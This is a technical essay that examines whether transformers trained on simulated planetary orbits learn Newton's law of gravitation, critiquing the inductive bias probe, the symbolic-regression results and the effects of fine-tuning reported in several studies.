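The usual remedy is to choose the explanation with the smallest *description length*, which is the number of bits (binary digits) needed to write down the law, the translation, the constants and any exceptions. Unlike Forster and Sober's penalty, which counts adjustable constants, description length also includes the formulas.

Our example has 1,000 solar systems with one planet each. We write formulas with an alphabet of 16 signs for variables, arithmetic and small numbers, so each sign takes 4 bits. A constant specified to about one part in a million takes 20 bits. We assume that every candidate fits the data equally well and needs one constant per system. We leave out the planets' starting positions and velocities because they add the same number of bits to every candidate's total.

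| Explanation | Law | Translation | Constants | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law, k/r^2 | 20 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,020 |
| Spring law, E/2×w, with Levi-Civita's translation | 20 | 16 | 20,000 | 20,036 |
| A separate five-sign formula for each system | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| One law, k×u, with a separate five-sign translation for each system | 12 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,012 |

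Levi-Civita's version needs only 16 bits more than Newton's, to encode the symbols w^2 and the r in dt = r ds. Both are about half as long as the patchwork. Moving the patchwork into the translation doesn't shorten the total, because the translation would then have to include the thousand formulas.

In the same count, marking one system as an exception takes 10 bits to identify it and 20 for its own formula. If Newton's law failed in ten systems, its total would rise by 300 bits to 20,320, still far below the patchwork's 40,000. It would stay below 40,000 until about two thirds of the systems were exceptions. Description length can therefore show how close a set of rules comes to being a single law, without requiring a sharp border between one law and many.

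The main weakness of comparing laws by description length is that the length depends on the language. Suppose a patchwork has just five formulas and switches between them at four values of the star's mass. The formulas take 100 bits and the four values another 80, which is only 160 bits more than Newton's law. Another language might have a single sign for a "grue-like" distance, whose relation to ordinary distance changes at those four masses. In that language, the patchwork would shrink to five signs, while Newton's law would need the four switches to define ordinary distance, so we would prefer the patchwork.

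The standard reply is that a dictionary can translate one language into another, and its length doesn't depend on the number of solar systems. If a dictionary in either direction takes 500 bits, changing the language can alter each total by at most 500 bits. That is too little to reverse a lead of almost 20,000 bits over a thousand separate formulas, but it could easily reverse a lead of 160. The reply is therefore much stronger when the patchwork needs new rules for new systems than when it has a few simple switches. Somebody could also design a language with all thousand formulas built in, though its dictionary would be very long, so researchers should choose the language before they examine the network.

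Icard and colleagues give some reason to think the choice of language isn't wholly arbitrary. They cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that favour short descriptions, so the principles that make a task easy to describe may resemble those a good learner uses. But this evidence doesn't identify the right language for a particular network. Researchers who use probes have faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and some have trained probes to minimise description length. Sutter and colleagues judge that the debate over probes was never settled.

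A short description that covers all the systems is good evidence of one law, but a long one may only mean that nobody has found the right change of variables. No general procedure can find the shortest description of a set of data, so the length of the best description a researcher has found is only an upper limit. For example, someone who mistook w for the planet's ordinary position would find that Newton's law failed, and might write a separate correction for every orbit. The description would stay long until somebody thought of squaring w and changing the time variable.

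## The orbit experiment and its five force laws

When Vafa and colleagues searched for a law of gravity in their network, they used only ordinary physical variables: the planet's mass, the star's mass and the distance between them. They had first tested more generally how the network handled unfamiliar tasks. They presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

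### Ten million solar systems

The training data came from simulations of 10 million solar systems, each with one star and one to ten planets. The simulations used Newton's laws but left out the pull between planets, because the planets were too light to affect one another much. The shapes of the orbits varied roughly as they do among known planets around other stars, with an average eccentricity of 0.22.

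Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations that cycled through the planets. With three planets, for example, the first three observations gave their positions at the start, and the next three gave their positions one time step later. The step was one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half, and a special token at the beginning indicated which. Every observation took two tokens, one for x and one for y, and the training set had 20 billion tokens.

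Vafa and colleagues cut each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins. Each bin is 0.014 AU wide, or about 2 million kilometres, and a planet like the Earth crosses roughly eight in a week. They also tried a network that output continuous coordinates, but the bins worked better. The transformer had 109 million weights in 12 layers and went through the training data 25 times.

On held-out orbits, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues also had it continue 200 held-out orbits by itself, using its own predictions as input for the next ones. They compared its mean squared error with the errors of two crude methods, one that always gives the planet's average position and one that repeats its last known position:

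| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position | 7.5 × 10⁻² | 5.5 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ |
| Last known position | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

One step ahead, the transformer's squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than the better crude method's. At 100 steps it is still about 1,000 times smaller, though the uncertainty is nearly as large as the error. The errors seem to be in units of 50 AU, half the width of the grid, because the first row would be far too small for orbits of this size if it were in AU. If so, the transformer's typical error is about 0.007 AU (half a bin) after one step and about 0.3 AU after 100 steps.

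### The inductive bias probe

"We know how to test whether an algorithm predicts well," Sendhil Mullainathan, the senior author, says in MIT's article about the work. He and his colleagues wanted a way to test whether the network had also understood what it was predicting, so they looked at how it learns new tasks.

A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to extrapolate from examples in one way rather than another. If 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 4, one learner may expect 3 to give 7, by adding 3 each time, and another may expect 9, by squaring. In Newtonian mechanics, the future of a planet orbiting a star depends only on its *state*, which consists of the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. In a plane, these come to six numbers. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network whose inductive bias follows Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate from these six numbers whenever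 it learns a new task that depends on them.

The *inductive bias probe* tests this in the following steps:

1. The researchers pick 100 orbit sequences at random and calculate the state at each moment.
2. They invent a quantity to predict, which is a weighted sum of the six numbers. To choose the weights, they draw 50 random sets and keep the one for which differences in the invented quantity best reflect differences in the state.
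3. They pick one moment from each sequence and calculate the invented quantity there. This gives a dataset of 100 examples, on which they fine-tune a copy of the transformer.
4. They repeat this until they have 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Each copy then makes predictions for the same held-out orbits.
6. The researchers take pairs of these held-out inputs and measure how far apart the predictions for the two inputs are.

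Each dataset has only 100 examples, so the network's predictions for new orbits depend heavily on what it had already learned. With enough examples, a large network could learn almost any quantity regardless of its earlier training. Using many invented quantities also keeps the result from depending on any one of them.

The probe also needs an *oracle*, a comparison model that is given the true state, because a distance between two predictions is hard to interpret without knowing how large it should be. The oracle shows what the test returns when a model extrapolates from the right quantities. Vafa and colleagues used two kinds of oracle, a linear formula and a very small neural network, and found similar results with both.

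Suppose the oracle predicts 3.0 for one orbit, 3.1 for a second and 7.0 for a third. For this task, the first two orbits have similar states, so a transformer that extrapolates from the state should give them similar values. It should give the third a value that differs from the first orbit's by about 4. If the transformer instead predicts 2 for the first orbit, 6 for the second and 2.1 for the third, it is grouping the orbits by something other than the state.

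Write d_O for the distance between the oracle's predictions for a pair and d_T for the distance between the transformer's. For each distance s, the probe then calculates

B(s) = average of d_T over all pairs for which d_O is close to s

For a transformer that extrapolates exactly as the oracle does, B(s) = s, a straight line at 45 degrees. In practice, Vafa and colleagues sampled 2,000 held-out inputs and sorted the pairs into 20 groups by d_O.

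The orbit transformer did poorly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that its inductive bias is not toward Newtonian state, even though it predicts orbits almost perfectly.

### Teaching the network to output forces

The probe uses invented quantities with no physical meaning. To see how far the network was from Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues also tested it on the gravitational force, which is a simple function of the state.

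They began with the planets of our own solar system and fine-tuned the transformer to output the force on each planet as a vector, meaning a size and a direction. It received the true force at 1% of the points on the eight orbits and had to predict the rest. With 1,000 observations per orbit, this would be about ten known forces for each planet. They also rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had size 1. Both masses then cancel, and the size of the force is just

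(smallest distance / current distance)²

For the Earth, whose distance from the Sun changes little, this value stays between 0.94 and 1. The network therefore mostly had to find the direction to the Sun, but its predictions were still poor.

The oracle for this task predicts the force at a given moment from the forces at the two most similar states among those with known forces. It does not contain Newton's formula either, but this simple method, known as nearest neighbours, predicted the forces well from the same share of known points.

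For the second force test, Vafa and colleagues used a larger and more varied set of systems and had the transformer predict only the size of the force, since the direction is always toward the star. They did not rescale the forces this time, to keep the effect of the star's mass. They fine-tuned the transformer on about 9,000 systems with one planet each and tested it on 1,000 others.

The orbits alone give almost no information about the planets' masses, so the researchers added two points from each test system, with their true forces, to the fine-tuning data. Within one system only the distance changes, so anyone who knows the law can calculate the other forces from a single known one. The researchers also made the task easier by testing the network only on the 5,000 moments whose states most closely resembled those in the fine-tuning data.

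### The search for a formula

Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that gives the network's predicted forces from the true values of the two masses and the distance. They ran it with a program called PySR, under these settings:

- A formula could have a size of at most 20.
- It could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, the exponential function and the inverse, 1/x.
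- An error below 10⁻⁸ counted as zero, and larger errors counted in proportion to their size.
- Each search started afresh three times, with 100 rounds each time, and the researchers kept the formula with the best score.

Newton's law fits comfortably within these limits. If each variable, constant and operation counts as one, the law has a size of about 10.

They ran the search five times, each time on a different random sample of 1,000 predictions from the test systems. They call each sample a "galaxy" because it contains points from many solar systems. Newton's law holds in all five samples, and according to the appendix, they all come from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test systems.

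In the table below, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's, following the order in which Vafa and colleagues introduce them. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula found | Physical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | Apart from rapid oscillations, the force grows with distance and then levels off, and heavier stars pull less. |
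| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | Distance and the star have no effect, and all planets as light as those in the simulations feel practically the same force. |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Only the planet's mass matters, and a change of less than 1% in it can nearly double the force or halve it. |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Gravity alternates between attraction and repulsion about every 3 AU, and the planet's mass shifts the places where it switches. |
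| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Only the star's mass matters, and the force rises and falls more than forty times between the lightest and the heaviest stars. |

None of the five formulas contains all three quantities in Newton's law, and three leave out distance altogether. The first comes closest to including everything, but its second factor increases with distance when the force should decrease. Around a star like the Sun, that factor doubles from 1 AU to 40 AU, while Newton's force becomes 1,600 times weaker. The first factor varies between 0.45 and 2.45, and near certain distances, such as 3.38 and 6.52 AU, it oscillates infinitely many times. In the fourth formula, the number 8569.2 has no special meaning, because a sine repeats every 2π and 5.2 would work just as well.

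The formulas for Galaxies 2, 3 and 5 each take the cosine of a sine or cosine. The result always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest force each formula allows is less than twice the weakest. In the simulations, the planets' masses alone can make one force 10,000 times stronger than another.

### Checks with the oracle and with two similar masses

A search that can't find Newton's law in data of this kind could produce strange formulas. To check this, Vafa and colleagues gave the nearest-neighbour oracle the same fine-tuning data and the true states, and had it predict the same held-out forces. They then ran the same symbolic regression on its predictions, and the search returned Newton's law for all five samples. The permitted operators, size limit and choice of test points therefore don't prevent the search from finding the law when a model predicts from the true state.

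In the simulated systems, the stars are so much heavier than their planets that the stars hardly move. As a second check, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would do better with just two bodies of comparable mass, training a new transformer on 10 million such systems. Both masses ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01 solar masses, and the coordinates were centred on the pair's centre of mass. This removes the difficulty with the planet's mass, because the positions now give the ratio of the masses (a body twice as heavy as its partner stays half as far from the centre of mass) and the timing of the orbit gives their sum.

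They also made the inductive bias probe easier. In the original version, the network had to make predictions for entirely new orbits. Now it saw the invented quantity at two moments on each orbit and had to predict it for the rest of the same orbit, which should help it with anything that stays constant along the way, such as the masses. The new transformer still did poorly, with its results well away from the 45-degree line. Symbolic regression on its force predictions gave

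F ∝ m₁ × 1/exp(r)

This formula looks more like a physical law than the earlier ones do. The force grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance, but it doesn't depend on the other mass, and it weakens at the wrong rate. Between 1 and 2 AU it falls by a factor of 2.7, where Newton's law gives 4. Between 1 and 10 AU it falls by a factor of about 8,100, where Newton's law gives 100. Vafa and colleagues call this formula nonsensical too.

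### Three language models from 2025

The orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates, but large language models have been trained on a great deal of text about gravity. Vafa and colleagues therefore also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from the first half of 2025, so the results may not apply to current ones.

The researchers could not fine-tune these models because they are proprietary, and running the full inductive bias probe would have been expensive, so they put the data in a prompt instead. For each of five random solar systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the true size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the other 440. The researchers told the model that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but they called the forces only "outcomes".

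The example prompt shows that someone who guessed the inverse-square law could have solved the task. In its third line, the planet is 27.0 AU from the sun and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the outcome by the distance squared gives 0.0212, and the next known outcome gives the same product. At the last position, 25.6 AU from the sun, the outcome should therefore be 0.0212/25.6², or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

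Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression on them gave F ∝ m₁ for both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which would make the force depend only on the planet's mass. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gave F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50), under which lighter stars pull harder and the force becomes infinite for a star with half the Sun's mass.

These formulas are simpler than those from the orbit transformer, but Vafa and colleagues caution that the difference may come from the setup, including the small number of solar systems. In the example prompt, the true force changes by only 11% from the first position to the last, while the forces in different systems differ by a factor of more than ten, so a formula that omits distance and contains only a mass can account for much of the variation. The poor answers are better evidence of failure than the formulas.

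### A different law for each sample

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the orbit transformer has not built a single universal law, and that it "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample". More generally, they describe the networks in their study, including those trained on other tasks such as the board game Othello, as behaving "as if they develop task-specific heuristics that fail to generalize". A heuristic here is a rule of thumb that works for a limited task. Both statements describe how the networks behave when they learn something new, and the words "as if" leave open what happens inside them.

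The conclusion is also limited to networks trained in this way. In MIT's article, Vafa says the team was asking whether AI systems have got from predictions to a model of the world "so far", not whether they ever could. He and his colleagues mention that Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbital data. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, whereas the transformer had to learn everything from the coordinates.

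Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe is limited because a researcher has to specify a theory before testing for it. The probe can show that a network doesn't extrapolate from Newtonian state, but it can't on its own identify the variables the network uses instead. They suggest that future work look for ways to construct a network's implicit theory from its behaviour.

In later work, Liu and colleagues ask why the transformer failed and how to fix it, while *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeats the experiment and argues that fine-tuning damages the knowledge it is supposed to reveal.

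## Do different formulas show different laws?

To get from five different formulas to "no single law", we need four premises:

1. The five samples are different contexts.
2. Symbolic regression returns the same formula every time if one law lies behind the numbers.
3. The orbits that the network receives determine the forces it has to predict.
4. The forces that the network predicts after fine-tuning show what it had learned before.

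If any of these is false, the formulas may differ for some reason other than a patchwork.

### Five draws from one pool

Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer recovers "a different law of gravitation depending on the slice of data". According to the appendix, these slices, which they call "galaxies", are random samples from one test set, not groups of systems with something in common, such as a heavy star. One fine-tuned network produced the forces for all of them.

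Random samples of this kind can't substitute for separate contexts, because each sample mixes them. Suppose the network held a patchwork, with an inverse-square law around stars lighter than two Suns and a spring law around heavier ones. About a third of the points in every sample would belong to light stars, and a reliable search would return the same two-part formula five times. If the network held a single law, a reliable search would return that law five times. Either way the five formulas would match, so the differences must come from the particular points in each sample or from the search, which is also partly random.

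The samples also share many of their solar systems. If the 5,000 test moments came evenly from all 1,000 test systems, each sample of 1,000 moments would include about 670 systems, and any two samples would have more than 400 in common. A fine-tuned network is a fixed function, so it gives the same force for the same moment of the same orbit, whichever sample includes it. It can't apply different laws to the same system depending on whether that system is in Galaxy 2 or Galaxy 3.

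Other passages in the paper allow different readings. The main text mentions "five different sets of randomly sampled galaxies", which could mean five fresh sets of solar systems, but fresh systems from the same distribution would contain the same mix of stars and planets. The caption to the formulas describes the transformer as "fine-tuned to different galaxy samples", which could mean five separately fine-tuned copies. In that case, the formulas would show that fine-tuning gives unstable results. The formulas don't show that the law depends on the solar system under any of these readings. To test whether it does, researchers would have to sort the systems before searching for formulas, for example by the mass of the star.

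The paper partly answers this objection. The search found Newton's law in all five samples of the oracle's predictions, so random sampling and a random search don't produce different formulas by themselves. Something about the transformer's predictions must make the search unstable. That could be a patchwork of rules, but it could also be something else.

### How a search can miss a law

The oracle test shows that the search works when the predictions stay close to Newton's law. The oracle's task was easier than the transformer's, because its input was the true state, including the planet's mass. The researchers also tested it only at moments that closely resembled its data, where a nearest-neighbour method is most accurate. The test therefore doesn't show what the search would return for predictions that follow Newton's law with much larger errors.

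Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, criticise the way standard programs choose a formula. The designers of these programs usually rely on rules of thumb to decide how to measure error, how to measure complexity and how to weigh one against the other. The program finds the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, then often picks the "elbow", the point where a simpler formula would raise the error most. PySR's score, which Vafa and colleagues used, is a rule of this kind. It measures how much the logarithm of the error falls for each unit of added complexity.

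A made-up example shows how easily such a rule can change its choice. The last two columns give the mean squared error in two samples:

| Formula | Size | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Some short formula | 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Newton's law | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In sample A, the short formula improves on the constant by 0.026 per unit of size, and Newton's law improves on the short formula by 0.024, so the rule picks the short formula. In sample B, the two values are 0.024 and 0.026, so the rule picks Newton's law. A change of about 1% in one error changes which formula the rule picks, although Newton's law fits best in both samples.

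Guimerà and Sales-Pardo propose giving every formula a probability instead. For a formula with k constants and N data points, they use the approximation

probability ∝ prior probability × exp(log-likelihood − ½(k + 1) log N)

The prior probability is how plausible the formula is before anyone looks at the data, and the extra 1 accounts for the unknown size of the errors. With 1,000 points, each constant lowers the exponent by 3.5, whereas Akaike's estimate deducts only 1. Ranking formulas by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by description length.

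If each sample has 1,000 points, Newton's law in the example has a log-likelihood 59 higher than the short formula's in sample A and 64 higher in sample B. If each unit of size adds 4 bits, as in the earlier count of description lengths, the penalty for its five extra units is about 14 on the same scale. Newton's law therefore still scores much higher in both samples. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also recommend keeping many formulas with their probabilities, not just the best one. If Vafa and colleagues had done this, we could see whether the same few formulas were plausible in all five samples.

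Even the best method fails when the data are noisy enough. *Uncovering the limits of model discovery*, a summary by researchers of their own paper in Nature Communications, describes this limit. When the data contain little noise, a method that handles the probabilities properly can always find the true formula. Above a certain level of noise, many other formulas become as plausible as the true one, and no method can identify it. The researchers found that this change is abrupt.

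Comparing the true law with one rival of the same length shows roughly why. Let d be the typical difference between their predictions and σ the typical error in the data. With N data points, the natural log of the ratio of the true law's probability to its rival's is on average N d²/(2σ²). With 1,000 points and d a tenth of σ, this is 5, which makes the true law about 150 times as probable as its rival. If d is a twentieth of σ, it is 1.25, which makes the true law only about 3.5 times as probable, so four such rivals are together more probable than the true law.

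This limit applies to the transformer only by analogy, because a network's errors aren't random noise. The same orbit always produces the same error, and the errors may depend on distance or mass in ways that more data won't average out. A direct control, which Vafa and colleagues don't report, would add errors of the same size and pattern as the transformer's to the predictions of Newton's law, then search for a formula in each of five samples. If the search still returned Newton's law each time, errors alone couldn't explain the five formulas.

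The formulas look like poor summaries of the predictions. The researchers trained the network to output the size of the force, which is never negative, but the formula for Galaxy 4 is negative at about half of all distances. The formula for Galaxy 3 includes the sine of 0.48/m₁, which changes so fast that planets of similar mass get nearly arbitrary values. A sine can come close to almost any set of values between −1 and 1 by adjusting one constant, its frequency, so a penalty on the formula's size understates this flexibility. The paper doesn't report how well each formula fits, or whether a formula from one sample also fits the other four.

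The search could also be unstable because the network follows a consistent law that has no short formula. Kepler's equation, which Vafa and colleagues solved to generate their orbits, is such a law:

E − e sin E = M

Here e is the eccentricity, M is an angle that grows steadily with time, and E is the angle that fixes the planet's position on its ellipse. The equation holds for every closed orbit, but no finite formula made of ordinary functions gives E in terms of M and e. A program limited to a size below 20 can only return approximations, and the best approximation may change from sample to sample.

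The search can also miss a simple law if that law depends on anything besides the two masses and the distance. Suppose a network always calculates the force as the planet's mass times its speed squared, divided by its distance r from the star. This is correct for circular orbits, but on an ellipse with semi-major axis a it gives 2 − r/a times the true force. At 1 AU from the star, the rule gives the right force for a planet with a semi-major axis of 1 AU and half the right force for one with a semi-major axis of ⅔ AU. The masses and the distance can be the same in both cases, so no formula in those three quantities can match both predictions, even though the network uses one rule throughout. A control with a known law of this kind would show whether the search returns the same approximation each time or five different ones.

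### A mass that the orbit doesn't reveal

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, describe a general problem for networks that learn by predicting observations. Different physical systems can look identical but respond differently when someone intervenes. They built tests for this in which the visible scene stays the same while the hidden physics changes. The same problem arises with light planets, since one can be 10,000 times as heavy as another and follow practically the same orbit. Only something like a push would reveal the difference.

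Since the force is proportional to the planet's mass, a network that applied Newton's law with the star's exact mass but a guessed value for the planet's mass would typically get a force too high or too low by a factor of about 14.

The wide range of masses also distorts the training. Vafa and colleagues kept the version of the network with the lowest mean squared error on the unscaled forces. With the masses they drew, the heaviest tenth of the planets accounts for 84% of the sum of the squared masses. Low error therefore depends mostly on a few heavy planets, especially those close to their stars, and the network can get most of the other forces badly wrong without raising the error much.

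The researchers tried to address this by including two known forces from each test system during training, but the network didn't receive those forces as input when it made its predictions. It could use them only if training had stored something like the planet's mass in the weights for each of the 1,000 test systems, and if the network could retrieve that information when given the matching orbit. Over 10,000 training steps with 64 orbits each, a given system came up about 64 times. A physicist who could see the known forces alongside the orbit would have a much easier problem.

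Testing the network only at moments that resembled the fine-tuning data may not have helped with the planet's mass either. The researchers measured resemblance by the distance between states. If they expressed mass in solar masses, the planet's mass contributed at most 0.001 to this distance, while positions can differ by tens of AU. Two moments could then count as nearly identical even if the planet in one was a thousand times as heavy as the planet in the other.

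The experiment with two bodies of similar mass is a better remedy, because both masses affect the motion. The search still returned a wrong formula, m₁/exp(r), so the hidden mass of a light planet can't be the whole explanation. But the masses may have been hard to infer there too, because Vafa and colleagues kept the other settings unchanged and bodies this light move slowly. If their masses add up to 0.01 solar masses and they are 21 AU apart, one orbit takes about 960 years. A sequence of 1,000 weekly observations covers less than 20 years, or about 2% of that orbit, which is almost straight. The sequences with six-month steps cover more of the orbit. The paper gives only one formula for this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the formulas vary between samples.

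Two other observations suggest that the planet's unknown mass isn't the whole explanation. A network that used Newton's law without information about this mass would minimise its squared error by using the average mass. Its predictions would then follow m₂/r², a short formula that the search should find in every sample, but none of the five formulas resembles it. The network's predictions were also poor in the test on our own solar system, where neither mass mattered. The unknown mass makes the larger test harder to interpret, but it doesn't explain why distance is missing from three of the five formulas.

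### What fine-tuning does to the network

Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by reading the forces from the network as it is. For *The Observer Effect in World Models*, a team trained a transformer of the same size on simulated orbits, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a linear probe to the activations in one of its deeper layers. The probe had to give the force on the planet at the next time step. The team fitted it on ordinary orbits and tested it on 50 sets of orbits in which quantities such as the star's mass lay outside the training range. (A table in the appendix lists "5 Galaxies" instead of 50 sets.) The results for several readouts were:

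| Readout | Average error | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 24.5% | 0.91 |
| Small nonlinear network on the same activations | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 81.5% | 0.05 |

A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and true values lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The fully fine-tuned network did worse than even the probe on the raw coordinates. Its correlation averaged 0.05 and varied widely between test sets, with a spread of 0.35. On the real solar system, its correlation for Jupiter was about −0.9, so the forces it predicted pointed away from the Sun.

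The team then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The weights changed by less than 2% in the early layers and by about 10% in the deep ones. On a scale where 1 means that a layer represents its inputs as it did before, the early layers stayed near 1 and the changed deep layers fell below 0.2. Among the neurons that had changed most, the highest correlation of any single neuron with the planet's speed or distance dropped by about 0.15, but the correlation with mass didn't drop. The team concludes that fine-tuning erased the changing quantities needed for the force and kept a constant one.

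Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. In the same paper, the team tested networks that had been trained to predict an exploding star but did it badly. A linear probe for the star's internal energy had an average error of 140%, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%. The new training had evidently supplied information that the original network lacked. So the output of a fine-tuned network can overstate or understate what the original had learned.

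This is a serious objection to the fourth premise, but the evidence for a Newtonian law inside the unchanged network is weaker than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. A wrong law can score about as high, since the correlation between 1/r and 1/r² is 0.90 if distances are spread evenly from 0.3 to 42 AU. The probe also did poorly on two planets in the real solar system, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus and an error of about 70% for Uranus.

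The team used symbolic regression on the probe's output and reports that it recovered the inverse-square law. The appendix lists three of the seven candidate formulas:

- 1/(1/r + 1.16), which grows with distance, from 0.46 at 1 AU to 0.84 at 40 AU.
- sin(sin(sin(0.07r) + 0.48)), which grows until about 22 AU and then shrinks.
- 0.1/r² plus a sine whose contents the appendix doesn't print.

The team calls the last formula the recovered law and its sine "residual noise". Its inverse-square term is 0.1 at 1 AU and only 0.001 at 10 AU, whereas a sine can be as large as 1. Unless the sine is tiny, it accounts for most of the predicted force at most distances. None of the three formulas is Newton's law, and one has the same kind of nested sines that the team describes as spurious in the fine-tuned network. The search for a formula seems unstable even without fine-tuning, which supports the doubts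 about symbolic regression more than it supports the claim that a law was recovered.

For comparison, the team prints a formula for the fine-tuned network that is identical to the Galaxy 1 formula, including both constants. The printed formula therefore probably comes from the original paper, not from the team's own fine-tuned network.

The explanation of the damage applies more narrowly than the paper implies. The team found that every star in the fine-tuning data had a mass of one Sun, and argues that this uniformity made the network more likely to discard speed and distance. This fits the test on our solar system, where all eight planets orbit the Sun. The rescaled forces there also depended little on distance for planets with nearly circular orbits. But the five formulas come from the larger test, in which the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. Uniform star masses can't be the reason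 for any damage that fine-tuning may have done to that network.

The team may also have caused more damage than Vafa and colleagues did. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step, and the team lists a rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning. For the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues tried rates of up to 0.0005 and found that 0.0002 worked best, a fifth of the team's rate.

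The measurement of what was lost is also indirect, because the drop of 0.15 refers to single neurons among those that changed most. The planet's distance could still be present in other neurons or in a combination of several. The comparison also lacks an untrained network as a control. Random layers can transform coordinates in many ways, and a linear probe might be able to use some of these transformations to calculate forces. Even with such a control, the probe couldn't show that the network uses the force to predict orbits.

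Vafa and colleagues could reply that they weren't trying to describe the unchanged network. They define a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained network, as a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into a predictor. A network whose knowledge of distance is lost during fine-tuning therefore fails their test. The inductive bias probe also predicts something useful, since in their experiments with the board game Othello, networks that did better on it tended to learn other tasks about the board more accurately.

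They also varied the length of fine-tuning in the Othello experiments. The transformer's two scores changed by only about 0.01 between 50 and 500 steps, which suggests that its poor result didn't come from fine-tuning for too long. But the damage could have happened in the first 50 steps, and the force test used 10,000 steps. Neither paper reports the most informative control, which would be to fine-tune a transformer already known to use Newton's law and see whether the search still finds the law afterwards.

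### What remains of the evidence

The five formulas do show that the fine-tuned network wasn't applying Newton's law with errors as small as the oracle's, because the same search found the law in the oracle's predictions but not in the network's. Nor did the network's predictions clearly follow m₂/r², as we'd expect if it had lacked only the planet's mass. Training on ten million solar systems hadn't prepared the network well enough to reach the inverse-square law after 10,000 further steps on labelled forces. That is a failure for anyone who hopes to adapt such a network to new problems in physics, whatever the network contained before fine-tuning.

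The formulas are much weaker evidence about whether the network holds one law or many. A patchwork could make the search unstable, but so could a single law with large errors from fine-tuning, or a consistent rule that depends on speed or the shape of the orbit. Five different formulas would be fairly likely in all three cases, so they give little reason to prefer one explanation over the others. A consistent but unfamiliar rule is the easiest to investigate directly, because researchers can propose a particular rule and look for its quantities in the unchanged network.

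## A consistent rule that is not the one tested for

A network can fail a test for Newton's law because it consistently follows a different rule. For planets, the obvious candidate is Kepler's method of continuing the ellipse. Liu and colleagues argue that transformers tend to learn this method, and that a few changes in training make them learn Newton's law instead.

### Two ways to continue an orbit

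An orbit from the Feynman lectures, calculated step by step with GM set to 1, shows how the methods differ. Its first three positions, 0.1 time units apart, are (0.500, 0), (0.480, 0.163) and (0.423, 0.313).

Newton's method needs only the last two positions. The acceleration at the third position is −2.90 in x and −2.15 in y, and the step formula then gives (0.337, 0.442) as the planet's next position.

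Kepler's method uses no force. Every ellipse with the star at one focus satisfies

r = p − e₁x − e₂y

where r is the distance from the star and p, e₁ and e₂ are constants. Together they fix the size of the ellipse, how elongated it is and which way it points. Three positions give three equations, and the solution here is p ≈ 0.66, e₁ ≈ 0.33 and e₂ ≈ 0. The semi-major axis is therefore 0.74, and Kepler's third law gives a period of 4.0. Because the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, we can also work out how far along the ellipse it will be after the next step, which is (0.338, 0.438). The two answers differ by less than 0.005, because the time step is rather long for Newton's method.

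### Coordinates instead of bins

Both methods need accurate positions. The orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues received positions as bin numbers, and each bin had its own embedding, a list of 768 adjustable numbers. Embeddings start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the axis. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

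Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the embeddings to the coordinates, using the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe's R² was about 0.86 for both x and y, but if every bin counts equally, its typical error is about 11 AU, more than twice Jupiter's distance from the Sun. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the probe's output, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

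Liu and colleagues call this poor map a "deal breaker" for learning any law of motion, which is too strong. The same network predicted the next position with a typical error of about half a bin, so it must have distinguished neighbouring bins somehow. They concede that the map could be stored in a nonlinear form, which their probe would miss.

To find out what makes the map better, they trained small transformers on sine waves. With V bins and D training tokens, the share of the variation that the probe left unexplained was roughly

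1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

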